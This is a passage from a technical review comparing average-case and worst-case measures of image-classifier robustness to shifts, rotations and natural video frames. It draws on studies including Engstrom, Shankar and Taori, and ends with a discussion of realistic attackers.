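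| Cyclic shift | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Rotation | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Scaling | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

A rotated copy changes the classifier's answer about twice as often as a shifted one, yet shifts and rotations appear equally harmful in the last column because each image was tested with eight shifted copies and only two rotated ones. With a single copy, as for scaling, the average-case and worst-case measurements are the same by definition. A worst-case figure from a finite set of trials should therefore be reported with the number of trials, and comparisons between kinds of transformation should use the same number for each.

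These failures are also concentrated in a subset of the pictures. If each shift independently had a 6.2% chance of changing the answer for any given picture, eight shifts would change at least one answer for 40% of the pictures, but the actual figure is 16.8%.

### When the ranking changes

In Shifman and Weiss's table, the six networks rank in the same order by consistency as by the worst-shift figure, both at one pixel and at nine. In the nearest-neighbour results, the two rankings also match at one pixel, but at nine pixels OpenCLIP and ConvNeXt-T swap places. ConvNeXt-T has the higher consistency (70.9% against 70.3%), but fewer of its pictures survive every shift (21.2% against 22.2%). The difference in surviving pictures is about ten in a thousand, which chance could explain.

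Michaeli and Soudry's three versions of XCiT-Small also rank in the same order on consistency and on worst-shift accuracy for half-pixel shifts, with the alias-free version first and the unmodified one last. A network with much better average-case results usually has better worst-case results too, because a lower mean p(x) tends to come with more pictures at p(x) = 0. The order is more likely to change when two networks have similar average-case results or had different kinds of training.

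One such reversal is between Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the one trained adversarially on pixel changes:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | Pixel-adversarial network |
|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| One random transformation | 60.9% | 58.3% |
| Worst of ten | 20.1% | 19.4% |
| Grid | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The ordinary network's lead shrinks from 12.4 points to 2.6 and then to 0.7, and on the grid it trails by 3.2 points. It classifies more transformed pictures correctly overall, but there are fewer pictures that it gets right under every transformation tested. Someone who tested only ten transformations per picture would not have noticed the reversal.

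Pixel-adversarial training is not necessarily a good way to improve worst-case geometric accuracy. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network had lower random accuracy (88.0% against 94.2%) and far lower grid accuracy.

Kanbak and colleagues tested ImageNet networks with random transformations as well as with the smallest transformation that changes the label. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better than the VGG networks under random transformations, but the order of the networks was different under minimal ones. The two scores were still correlated, and both rose with depth within each family. Part of the disagreement may come from ManiFool's search errors, which affect only the minimal scores.

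### How training changes the gap

Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of training on shifted and rotated pictures. Random augmentation applies one random transformation to each picture every time the network processes it. Worst-of-10 training applies ten random transformations to each picture, runs the network on all ten results, and trains on the one with the highest loss, which makes training take about six times as long.

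| Dataset and training | Ordinary accuracy | Random accuracy | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
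| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Random augmentation nearly closed the gap between random and grid accuracy on MNIST and almost halved it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it widened the gap, raising random accuracy by 5.2 points but grid accuracy by only 1.5. Worst-of-10 training narrowed the ImageNet gap, raising random accuracy by 9.8 points and grid accuracy by 21.3.

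For shifts alone on ImageNet, random augmentation lowered accuracy under the worst shift from 60.4% to 45.7%, even though the augmentation included shifts. Accuracy under a random shift fell by only 3 points. Much of the drop under the worst shift probably reflects a 10-point drop in accuracy on untransformed pictures, which worst-of-10 training avoided.

The formulas may explain why the two methods act differently. If training reduced the error rate directly, random augmentation would minimise the mean of p(x), and lowering p(x) by one percentage point would lower that mean equally for any picture. Worst-of-10 training would minimise the mean of 1 − (1 − p(x))¹⁰, whose slope is 10(1 − p(x))⁹. The slope is 9.1 at p = 0.01, 1.3 at p = 0.2 and 0.02 at p = 0.5. Worst-of-10 training would therefore focus on removing rare failures, which create the gap between random accuracy and grid accuracy.

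This argument is incomplete, because networks train on a loss that also depends on how wrong the scores are. It also implies that worst-of-10 training should reduce random accuracy, but on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet this training raised random accuracy more than augmentation did. Random accuracy did fall slightly when the training range was wider than the test range. On CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 4 pixels gave 2 points higher grid accuracy and 0.2 points lower random accuracy than training on the test range.

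The random crops in standard training also affect the gap between average-case and worst-case accuracy. Without them, the ImageNet network's random accuracy was 59.1% instead of 63.4%, while its grid accuracy was about half as high, at 16.5% instead of 31.4%.

#### Fine-tuning with ManiFool

Kanbak and colleagues trained on minimal label-changing transformations instead. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, used ManiFool to create an affine transformation of each training picture that changed its label, and continued training on the results. For comparison, they continued training on randomly transformed pictures, whose distance from the original equalled the median distance of the ManiFool pictures, and on the original pictures. After one extra pass through the data, the invariance scores were:

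| Extra training on | Invariance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| Original pictures | 1.10 |
| Randomly transformed pictures | 1.55 |
| ManiFool pictures | 1.78 |

The higher score after training on ManiFool images could partly be an artefact, because the same search produced both the training images and the test result. A network might learn to make the search fail without becoming more invariant. The results for random transformations, which don't depend on the search, are evidence against this explanation. At a normalised distance of 2.5, the rate of label changes under random affine transformations fell by more than 20%. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 0.6%.

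Training on the worst case therefore improved the average case in both groups' experiments. Engstrom and colleagues consider training with ManiFool less effective than worst-of-10 training, which they attribute to gradient searches working poorly on shifts and rotations.

#### Voting over random transformations

Voting can also convert average-case accuracy into worst-case accuracy after training. Engstrom and colleagues applied several small random transformations to each test picture, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of its size, and used the most common label. This corrects errors that are rare among the transformations near a given view, but makes the error rate worse where most of them get the same wrong label. If the network is wrong on 10% of the nearby transformations, a majority of eleven votes is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If it is wrong on 60%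 of them with the same wrong label, voting raises the error rate to about 75%.

Voting raised the standard ImageNet network's grid accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 2.8 points. On MNIST, voting lowered the standard network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. When the test has already rotated a digit by 30 degrees, voting can increase the rotation to as much as 45 degrees, and a network trained without rotated pictures is likely to fail often at such angles. Combined with worst-of-10 training, voting brought grid accuracy to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

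### Measures between the extremes

An average can hide a picture that fails under a fifth of all transformations, while a worst-case figure counts that picture the same as one that fails at a single angle. Proving a lower bound on the worst-case figure is also very hard. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) used a verifier to test a network that decides whether a runway is visible from an aircraft. The verifier covered every camera movement within a given range, using homographies, which describe how a picture of a flat surface changes when the camera moves. It certified only 16% of the test pictures for camera movements of up to 10 cm, and 1% for rotations of up to 1 degree. Certified shares are lower bounds, so the true figures could be much higher.

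#### A tolerated failure fraction

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose to accept a small share ρ of failures:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of pictures with p(x) ≤ ρ.

Setting ρ = 0 gives the worst-case accuracy, except that it doesn't count failures that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Random sampling can check whether p(x) is within a small positive tolerance, but it can't confirm that p(x) = 0. If the classifier correctly classifies 300 random transformations of a picture without an error, the picture's failure fraction is very probably below 1%.

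Random accuracy also limits how many pictures can have a failure fraction above the tolerance ρ. The average failure fraction, E[p(x)], is at least ρ times the share of such pictures, so that share is at most E[p(x)] / ρ. For example, if a network has 2% random failures, at most 20% of pictures can exceed a tolerance of 10%.

Robey and colleagues tested the idea with pixel noise rather than geometric transformations. On CIFAR-10, they let every pixel value change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps and drew 100 noise patterns per image. They compared ordinary training, a standard form of adversarial training, and their own method, which trains on the highest losses among random draws.

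| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Robey's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 94.4% | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy under random noise | 91.3% | 84.2% | 93.8% |
| ProbAcc, 10% tolerated | 86.4% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| ProbAcc, 5% tolerated | 84.2% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| ProbAcc, 1% tolerated | 79.2% | 82.3% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy under the worst noise found | 1.3% | 47.1% | 0.7% |

Ordinary training scores higher than adversarial training at tolerances down to 5%, but lower at 1%. Robey's method scores highest at every tolerance in the table but has the lowest accuracy under worst-case noise. Its remaining failures must occupy such a tiny part of the possible noise patterns that random sampling misses them, although a gradient search finds them.

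This drop between a 1% tolerance and the worst case is probably less extreme for geometric transformations. Noise can change 3,072 values independently in a CIFAR-10 image, whereas a shift combined with a rotation has three parameters. On the 775-point grid, a single failing point already makes p(x) 0.13%. Nobody has shown how large the drop is for geometric transformations, since neither Robey and colleagues nor the benchmark that followed tested shifts or rotations.

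The choice of tolerance ρ can change how networks rank. In the example with 100 pictures, every picture fails for the spread network at a tolerance of 5% and every picture passes at 10%, while the other two networks score 90% and 80% at both tolerances. Plotting the score against tolerance would show this jump. Small tolerances also require many draws per picture. With 100 draws and a tolerance of 1%, a picture passes if at most one draw fails, so a picture whose true failure fraction is 2% passes 40% of the time.

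In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) evaluated 229 models using tolerated failure fractions, again with pixel noise. They conclude that adversarial training generally improves both average-case and worst-case robustness, while methods designed for the average case improve worst-case robustness little. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, training on random noise raised the share of correct predictions that stayed correct under random noise from 97.6% to 99.1%, but accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at 0%. Adversarial training raised that share to 99.6% and accuracy under the strongest attack to 46.3%.

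These averages count only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise. Zhang and colleagues criticise Robey's code for including the others, arguing that a stable wrong answer is not meaningful robustness. But Robey and colleagues define ProbAcc to require the correct label, so a stable wrong answer counts as a failure. Leaving out the pictures mislabelled without noise also changes the ranking. The ordinary ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 94.9% without noise, and the adversarially trained one 83.8%. Multiplying these by the surviving shares gives about 93% and 84% of all test pictures under random noise, which puts the ordinary network well ahead. A study of invariance alone can reasonably leave out the initial errors if it reports the accuracy next to the result.

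#### Quantiles, tail averages and power means

The same idea applies to the loss, which measures how wrong the scores are. Suppose ten shifts of a picture give losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.73 |
| Quantile that tolerates 20% | 0.5 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 2.75 |
| Power mean, q = 2 | 1.37 |
| Power mean, q = 10 | 3.18 |
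| Power mean, q = 100 | 3.91 |
| Maximum | 4.0 |

The quantile is the smallest value that at most 20% of the losses exceed. It is below the mean here because it doesn't depend on how large the top two losses are, and it would still be 0.5 if the largest were 400. Robey and colleagues define their training goal with such a quantile but in practice minimise the tail average, which is never lower than the quantile and is much easier to optimise. Financial analysts use the same two measures for the risk of large losses, and call the quantile "value at risk" and the tail average "conditional value at risk".

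Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use power means. For a loss ℓ and an exponent q,

power mean = (E[ℓ^q])^(1/q),

where the average is over the transformations of one picture. With q = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and the value approaches the maximum. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the power mean is p(x)^(1/q). A failure fraction of 0.1% then gives 0.001 at q = 1, 0.50 at q = 10 and 0.99 at q = 1,000, so a large q treats even a rare failure almost like a certain one.

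For large q, plain random sampling gives values that are too low, because it seldom hits the rare transformations with a high loss. Rice and colleagues therefore move the sampling gradually towards them:

1. Start with a random transformation and an exponent t = 0, at which every transformation in the range is equally likely.
2. Raise t in small steps up to q. At each step, change the transformation at random and accept or reject the changes so that a transformation with loss ℓ becomes likely in proportion to ℓᵗ.
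3. Record the loss at each step.
4. Take the geometric mean of the recorded losses as the estimate of the power mean.

One of the few tests of a measure between the average and worst case on geometric transformations used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with mirroring, rotations of up to 10 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and crops of up to 4 pixels.

| Average loss | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Highest loss found |
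|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.44 | 2.45 | 4.64 | 4.89 | 5.63 |
| Random augmentation | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

Random augmentation reduced the loss by 58% at q = 1 and by 64% for the highest loss found, so the network trained with it has the lower loss at every q. With pixel noise on CIFAR-10, the ranking depends on q. The ordinary network has a lower loss than an adversarially trained one at q = 1 (0.45 against 0.73) but a higher loss at q = 10 (0.84 against 0.73).

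For the standard network at q = 1,000, plain sampling with 500 draws gave only 3.87, while the gradual method gave 4.89. The choice of estimator can therefore matter as much as the choice of q. The exponent also has no everyday meaning, so it is much harder to explain than a tolerated failure fraction of 1%. Robey and colleagues object that nobody can say what robustness q = 10 guarantees.

#### The distance at which half the transformations change the label

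Kanbak and colleagues instead fix the failure rate and measure how large random transformations must be to reach it. Their random score is the smallest distance r at which at least half of random transformations change the label. To estimate it, they pick a random combination of small shifts, rotations and other changes, and enlarge it until the transformed picture is at distance r from the original. On ImageNet, they used 5,000 pictures with ten transformations each and repeated the test for distances from 0 to 10.

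The random score is in the same units as ManiFool's minimal score, so we can compare how far a random transformation and a carefully chosen one must go to change the label. But the random score still averages over pictures. It is the same if the label changes at distance r under half the transformations of every picture or under all the transformations of half the pictures.

Kanbak and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of one half is arbitrary. A lower threshold, such as 1%, would detect rarer failures, but the random score would still differ from the minimal score. The most fragile pictures alone could account for the 1% of label changes, whereas the minimal score averages the smallest label-changing distance over all pictures. One could instead find, for each picture, the distance at which half the transformations change its label, and then average those distances.

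## Tests against natural video

Synthetic tests transform a still picture by a known amount. In a real recording, the camera turns and travels, objects move by themselves, and light, focus, blur and compression change at the same time. Shifman and Weiss note that a crop shift imitates one of these movements, a small rotation of the camera around its optical centre. Michaeli and Soudry say it imitates a sideways movement of the camera, but that is accurate only if everything in view is about equally far away, because near objects otherwise move further across the picture than distant ones.

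Video is a useful check on the synthetic tests. If networks that tolerate artificial shifts also give the same label from one video frame to the next, researchers can use the synthetic tests in place of video. Video gives less information about the causes of errors, though, since a wrong label in the next frame could come from movement, blur or a change in the light.

### Neighbouring frames on YouTube

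Gu and colleagues used YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of 380,000 video segments that each show an object in a natural setting for 15 to 20 seconds. They selected 56,209 "anchor frames" in 23 categories and divided them into training and test sets. To test the networks, they also used the five frames before and the five after each anchor frame, which the networks had not seen in training. At 15 frames per second, the furthest of these neighbours is a third of a second from its anchor.

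The score is the accuracy on a neighbouring frame, given a correct label on the anchor frame:

robustness = P(f(neighbour) = y | f(anchor) = y).

If a network correctly labels 800 anchor frames and 776 of the 800 frames one step after them, its score at that distance is 97%. This is an average-case measurement because each neighbouring frame counts separately.

Gu and colleagues computed this score for 24 networks, two for each of 12 architectures. They then applied ten synthetic changes to the anchor frames, each at five strengths, and calculated how closely robustness to each change correlated with robustness to video across the 24 networks. These are eight of the ten:

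| Synthetic change | Correlation with video |
|---|---|
| Small crop shift | 0.97 |
| Saturation | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 0.93 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 |
| Coarser pixels | −0.10 |

They conclude that small shifts and colour changes are good substitutes when suitable videos are not available.

The table calls for some caution because robustness to saturation changes, which move nothing in the picture, predicts robustness to video almost as well as robustness to shifts does. A common cause would explain this, and accuracy is the obvious candidate because it rose together with robustness to shifts, colour changes and video. Counting only correctly labelled anchor frames does not remove the influence of accuracy, because a more accurate network tends to give the correct category a larger lead, so its correct labels survive small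 changes of many kinds.

The choice of networks may have strengthened the correlation too. The 12 networks trained from scratch were 72.5% to 80.4% accurate, and the 12 that started from ImageNet models were 83.9% to 88.7% accurate. When one group does better on everything, the correlation across both groups can be high even if the correlation within each is weak.

How much of the 0.97 would remain without accuracy depends on how strongly accuracy correlates with each of the two scores. If both correlations equal a, the remaining (partial) correlation is

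(0.97 − a²) / (1 − a²).

This gives 0.69 for a = 0.95 and 0.24 for a = 0.98, so a correlation of 0.97 is compatible with either a strong or a weak link between shifts and video.

### Distance in pixel values

Gu and colleagues also compared the changes between video frames with adversarial changes to pixel values. Adversarial changes are usually limited so that no pixel value changes by more than, say, 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. Among 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel averaged 213, and only 1.6% of pairs stayed within the limit. Among pairs where the network labelled the anchor frame correctly but its neighbour wrongly, less than 0.01% stayed within it.

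This is expected from movement. If a dark roof with a pixel value of 20 meets a bright sky with a value of 230, shifting the picture by one pixel changes the pixels along the edge by 210. A single such pixel puts the whole picture outside the limit, even if a person sees no difference.

The finding is a good argument against using robustness within a pixel limit as a direct measure of robustness to natural movement. It does not count against worst-case geometric tests, such as the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues, because those tests limit the shift or angle rather than the change in each pixel. Most of the pictures they produce would also lie far outside the pixel limit.

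### Reviewed frames and the worst neighbour

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, objected that nobody had looked at the frames in Gu and colleagues' test. When the camera or the object moves fast, neighbouring frames can differ a lot, and a wrong label on the second frame may be understandable.

ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust are two test sets built with human review. The first comes from ImageNet-Vid, a video collection with 30 categories, and the second from the YouTube collection that Gu and colleagues used. For each video, the researchers picked one anchor frame at random and took up to ten frames on either side, which covers about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four experts then compared each neighbouring frame with its anchor, one pair at a time, because people easily overlook large changes when they watch a whole sequence. They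 marked a pair as dissimilar if there was significant motion, a significant change of background or blur, or a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, that only one frame showed. They then reviewed the doubtful pairs together and kept a frame only if a strict majority considered it similar.

The experts accepted 81% of the 71,660 pairs, leaving 3,139 sets of similar frames, usually with 20 neighbours each. The YouTube labels name only one object per frame, so the experts had to add missing labels to 41% of the accepted anchor frames from that collection. With incomplete labels, a network that switches from "dog" to "person" in a picture containing both appears to make an error.

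The score, called pm-k for "plus or minus k frames", is

pm-k accuracy = share of anchors with f(b) = y for every reviewed frame b within k frames.

A set counts as an error if any of its 20 or so neighbouring frames is mislabelled. In terms of the failure fraction p(x), the recorded frames replace the transformation set, and a set is correct only if p(x) = 0. pm-k is therefore a worst-case measurement, but over changes determined by the camera operator and the scene. A grid search also covers combinations of shift and angle that the camera never produced.

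The published version of the paper, by Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021), added CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts. Each cell gives the accuracy on the anchor frames, then the pm-10 accuracy, with the drop in brackets:

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 67.5%, 52.5% (15.0) | 57.0%, 43.8% (13.2) |
| ResNet-50, also trained on video frames | 80.8%, 65.7% (15.1) | 91.4%, 82.0% (9.4) |
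| ResNet-152, also trained on video frames | 84.8%, 70.2% (14.6) | 92.9%, 84.7% (8.2) |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarially trained | 54.3%, 40.8% (13.5) | 53.6%, 43.2% (10.4) |
| CLIP | 95.3%, 89.2% (6.1) | 95.2%, 88.5% (6.7) |

The abstract gives median drops of 16 and 10 points, but the results for individual networks in the 2019 version have medians of about 17 and 15. Training on video frames made ResNet-50 much more accurate on ImageNet-Vid-Robust but did not reduce its drop. CLIP did far better than the others, but still mislabelled at least one near-identical neighbouring frame for 6% to 7% of the anchor frames it labelled correctly.

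Shankar and colleagues also tried training on the worst neighbouring frame, the video counterpart of worst-of-10 training. This reduced ResNet-50's accuracy drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from 15.1 to 6.4 points, but also lowered its accuracy on the anchor frames from 80.8% to 36.2%. Worst-of-10 training on synthetic shifts and rotations did not cause such a loss of accuracy. *Instant Video Models* (2025) instead adds small adapters to an existing image network to steady its output from frame to frame, and bases its definitions of stability on the measures by Hendrycks and Dietterich.

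#### Why the two studies report such different drops

According to Shankar and colleagues, the best networks in Gu and colleagues' test lost only about 3% of their accuracy over 0.3 seconds. Unreviewed frames should make the loss larger, so they cannot explain why this figure is so low. For the ResNet-152 in the table, the review reduced the drop by less than 2 points on either test set, so most of the drop remains on frames that people consider similar. The criticism of unreviewed frames is fair, but they affect the size of the result less than the choice of score does.

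Suppose a network labels 100 anchor frames correctly but mislabels 60 of their 2,000 neighbours. The average-case loss is 3%. The pm-10 accuracy is 97% if the 60 errors all fall in three videos, and 40% if they fall in 60 different videos.

The worst frame also differs between networks. Shankar and colleagues tested every network on the same frame for each anchor, choosing the neighbour that most networks got wrong. Accuracy still fell substantially, but by less than when each network was tested on its own worst frame.

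Compression is harder to rule out. Video formats store some frames in full and others as changes from earlier or later frames. Excluding the frames stored as changes from earlier ones reduced the ResNet-152's drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from 14.6 points to 10.2. Shankar and colleagues consider such differences modest. Part of the reduction may have other causes, since fewer neighbours give a network fewer chances to fail, and only 415 of the 1,109 anchor frames remained in this comparison. ResNet-50 networks trained on noise, blur or JPEG artefacts also had drops about as large as an ordinary ResNet-50's, which suggests that compression is not the main cause.

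### Shift scores and video at equal accuracy

Five architectures have both pm-10 results and results for Zhang's measure of consistency under random crop shifts, which allows a rough comparison. The last two columns give the drop from anchor accuracy to pm-10 accuracy, divided by anchor accuracy.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Consistency under shifts | Loss, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Loss, YTBB-Robust |
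|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 78.2% | 35% | 33% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 85.1% | 33% | 30% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 88.5% | 30% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 89.2% | 22% | 23% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 89.8% | 25% | 26% |

Consistency correctly predicts the networks' order on video, except for the last two, whose difference is small enough to be due to chance. But ranking the networks by ImageNet accuracy alone gives exactly the same predicted order.

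Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, controlled for accuracy when comparing the robustness of 204 ImageNet networks. They fitted a curve through the standard networks' results to predict pm-10 accuracy from anchor accuracy. A network's effective robustness is its distance above or below that curve. If networks with 70% accuracy on the anchor frames usually reach 54% on the worst neighbours, one that reaches 58% has an effective robustness of 4 points.

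They calculated effective robustness to synthetic changes in the same way and correlated the two, leaving out the standard networks. The order in Gu and colleagues' table is almost reversed:

| Synthetic change | Gu and colleagues | Taori and colleagues, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Taori and colleagues, YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
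| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Coarser pixels | −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Accuracy is probably not the only reason, because the two studies also differ in their networks, their scores and their review of frames. But one result suggests that the original correlation for colour was largely a by-product. A network trained on pictures with altered saturation lost 1% of its accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12%. On video, the first network lost 18% and the ordinary one lost 19%.

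Taori and colleagues did not include shifts or rotations of the whole picture among their synthetic tests, so there is no corrected counterpart to the 0.97. The closest test stretches the picture locally and had correlations of 0.75 and 0.63. Robustness to small adversarial changes in pixel values had the highest average correlation over the two video sets (0.84 and 0.70), although such changes hardly ever occur between frames. This high correlation comes mainly from the adversarially trained networks, which did better on video than their accuracy would suggest, by 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But adversarial training also lowered their accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s labelled all neighbours correctly for 8.5 points fewer anchors than an ordinary ResNet-50.

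The 204 networks also included some with Zhang's blur before subsampling and some trained on rotated pictures. If tolerance of synthetic shifts or rotations carried over to video, these networks should have departed from the general trend. But Taori and colleagues name only two notable exceptions, the adversarially trained networks and the Noisy Student network. A small benefit could have gone unnoticed, because the blur raises ResNet-50's consistency by only 2 points and the margin of error on ImageNet-Vid-Robust is about 3 points either way. Both exceptions also had low flip rates on ImageNet-P, so those flip rates may help predict robustness on video beyond what accuracy predicts, though two cases are too few to settle this.

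### Controlled cameras and changes of viewpoint

In a laboratory, researchers can separate changes that occur together in video. *What can we learn about CNNs* (2015) introduced a collection of objects photographed on a turntable, with 8 angles, 11 cameras on an arch, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus settings. This gives 1,320 pictures of each object against each background, and researchers can vary the angle while keeping the lighting and focus fixed. However, the turntable moved 45 degrees at a time, far more than an object usually turns between two video frames.

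Computer models of objects allow smaller steps between viewpoints. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) used pictures of 8,200 household objects, rendered every 5 degrees around each object, and real videos filmed by people walking around an object. Their instability score for a viewpoint is the average distance between its features and those of the neighbouring viewpoints. They called the 3% of viewpoints with the highest scores unstable and divided them into two groups. In "accidental" views, the camera's position hides the object's shape, as when a painting is seen edge-on. The rest are mostly unusual views, such as an object upside down.

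| CLIP's accuracy | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered objects, correct label in the top five | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| Real videos, correct label first | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |

Large feature movements were therefore associated with wrong labels. This supports the feature-based measures, at least for real changes of viewpoint. Not every such error is a defect, because a person may not recognise a painting from its edge either. The nine networks agreed moderately on which views were accidental (an overlap of 0.52, where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on which were unusual (0.12). Difficult views chosen with one network may therefore be easy for another.

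*Objaverse* (2022) tested CLIP models on 12 pictures of each object, taken from random orientations. A model's accuracy on a random picture was far below the share of objects it recognised in at least one of the 12, which means that the models recognised many objects from some orientations but not others.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that networks trained on rotated pictures handle rotation in the picture plane well but still have trouble when the object turns in depth. This is plausible, because rotating a photograph only rearranges what it already shows, whereas turning an object reveals some parts and hides others.

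Recent studies of viewpoint mostly use tasks other than classification. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) measured how well models could segment objects seen from unfamiliar camera positions. DINOv3 generally did best, but it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme viewpoints. DINOv2 was among the four best models, although its features had changed most steeply in Qiu and colleagues' test with rotated letters. A rotation score would have been a poor predictor of performance here, but the two studies' images and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion.

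*PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well models could judge a task's progress from pictures. When the camera position differed from the one in the demonstration, the error score of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, rose from 14.6 to 20.5. The smaller GPT-5-mini had a higher error score in both cases, but its score rose less, from 19.8 to 21.1.

A synthetic rotation test predicted natural results in *Which Way Is Up?* (2026), which tested models that estimate camera positions from a set of photographs. Turning three of twelve photographs sideways reduced accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.36 for Depth Anything 3, 0.18 for MapAnything and 0.03 for VGGT-Ω. For photographs that were already sideways in one of the datasets, the losses were 0.29, 0.29 and 0.04. The synthetic test correctly identified the most robust model but underestimated the loss for MapAnything. Good agreement is easier to achieve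 here than with video because a photograph stored sideways differs from an upright one by exactly the quarter turn that the synthetic test applies.

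## Which measurement reflects the risk in deployment

Anyone who plans to use a classifier has to choose between measurements that differ widely for the same network. The standard ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues tested labelled 63% of pictures correctly in a random pose (a combination of shift and rotation), but only 31% in every pose on the grid. The relevant figure depends on who or what determines the pose, how many pictures the system processes and how serious an error would be.

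### The arguments for each measurement

Hendrycks and Dietterich favour the average case. They define perturbation robustness as

E[P(f(ε(x)) = f(x))],

where x is a random picture and ε a random perturbation that is about as likely as in the real world. They point to speech recognition, where researchers concentrate on street noise, background chatter and wind because these disturbances are "ever-present and unsolved". They also argue that erratic predictions undermine users' trust.

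The definition suits anyone who wants to predict the number of label changes in deployment, but ImageNet-P only approximates it, because the mean flip rate does not weight perturbation types by how often they occur. A user would still have to find out how often their camera shifts or tilts.

Kanbak and colleagues measure the worst case because such failures can be "quite problematic for sensitive applications". But high stakes alone don't require a worst-case measure, because an average can weight errors by their cost. If one picture in 10,000 leads to an error that costs a million dollars, the expected cost is 100 dollars per picture.

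A better reason to use the worst case is that the distribution of poses is often unknown. An image classified correctly at every grid point is classified correctly at whichever of those points the camera produces, so accuracy under any distribution over the grid is at least the grid accuracy. This lower limit is a useful 97.3% for the MNIST network with worst-of-10 training, but for the standard ImageNet network it is 31.4%, which is too low to help much.

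Engstrom and colleagues argue that worst-case weakness matters even without an attacker, because a few random tries are enough to expose it. Such failures were common in their ImageNet network. At least 37% of the pictures it labelled correctly at first were mislabelled in at least one of ten random poses. But someone who takes a single photograph faces the average-case accuracy of 63%, not the worst-of-10 accuracy of 48%. The drop from 76% on the original pictures to 63% is therefore more direct evidence of the risk in ordinary use.

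### Which attackers are realistic

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they are free to change:

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with changes nobody can notice | No convincing example found |
| A given picture with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
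| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content | An advertisement in a spam email |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Shifts and rotations are most useful to the second kind of attacker. People who watch a pirated match will accept a different crop or a wide border, and pirates already crop videos or film a television screen. Pirates have no reason to limit themselves to rotations of 30 degrees or shifts of 10% of the picture's width. Accuracy under the worst small rotation or shift therefore probably overstates how well a filter would resist them.

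Subtle attacks on self-driving cars are less plausible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from any viewpoint. Gilmer and colleagues add that these cars must handle missing signs anyway, since wind can blow signs over.

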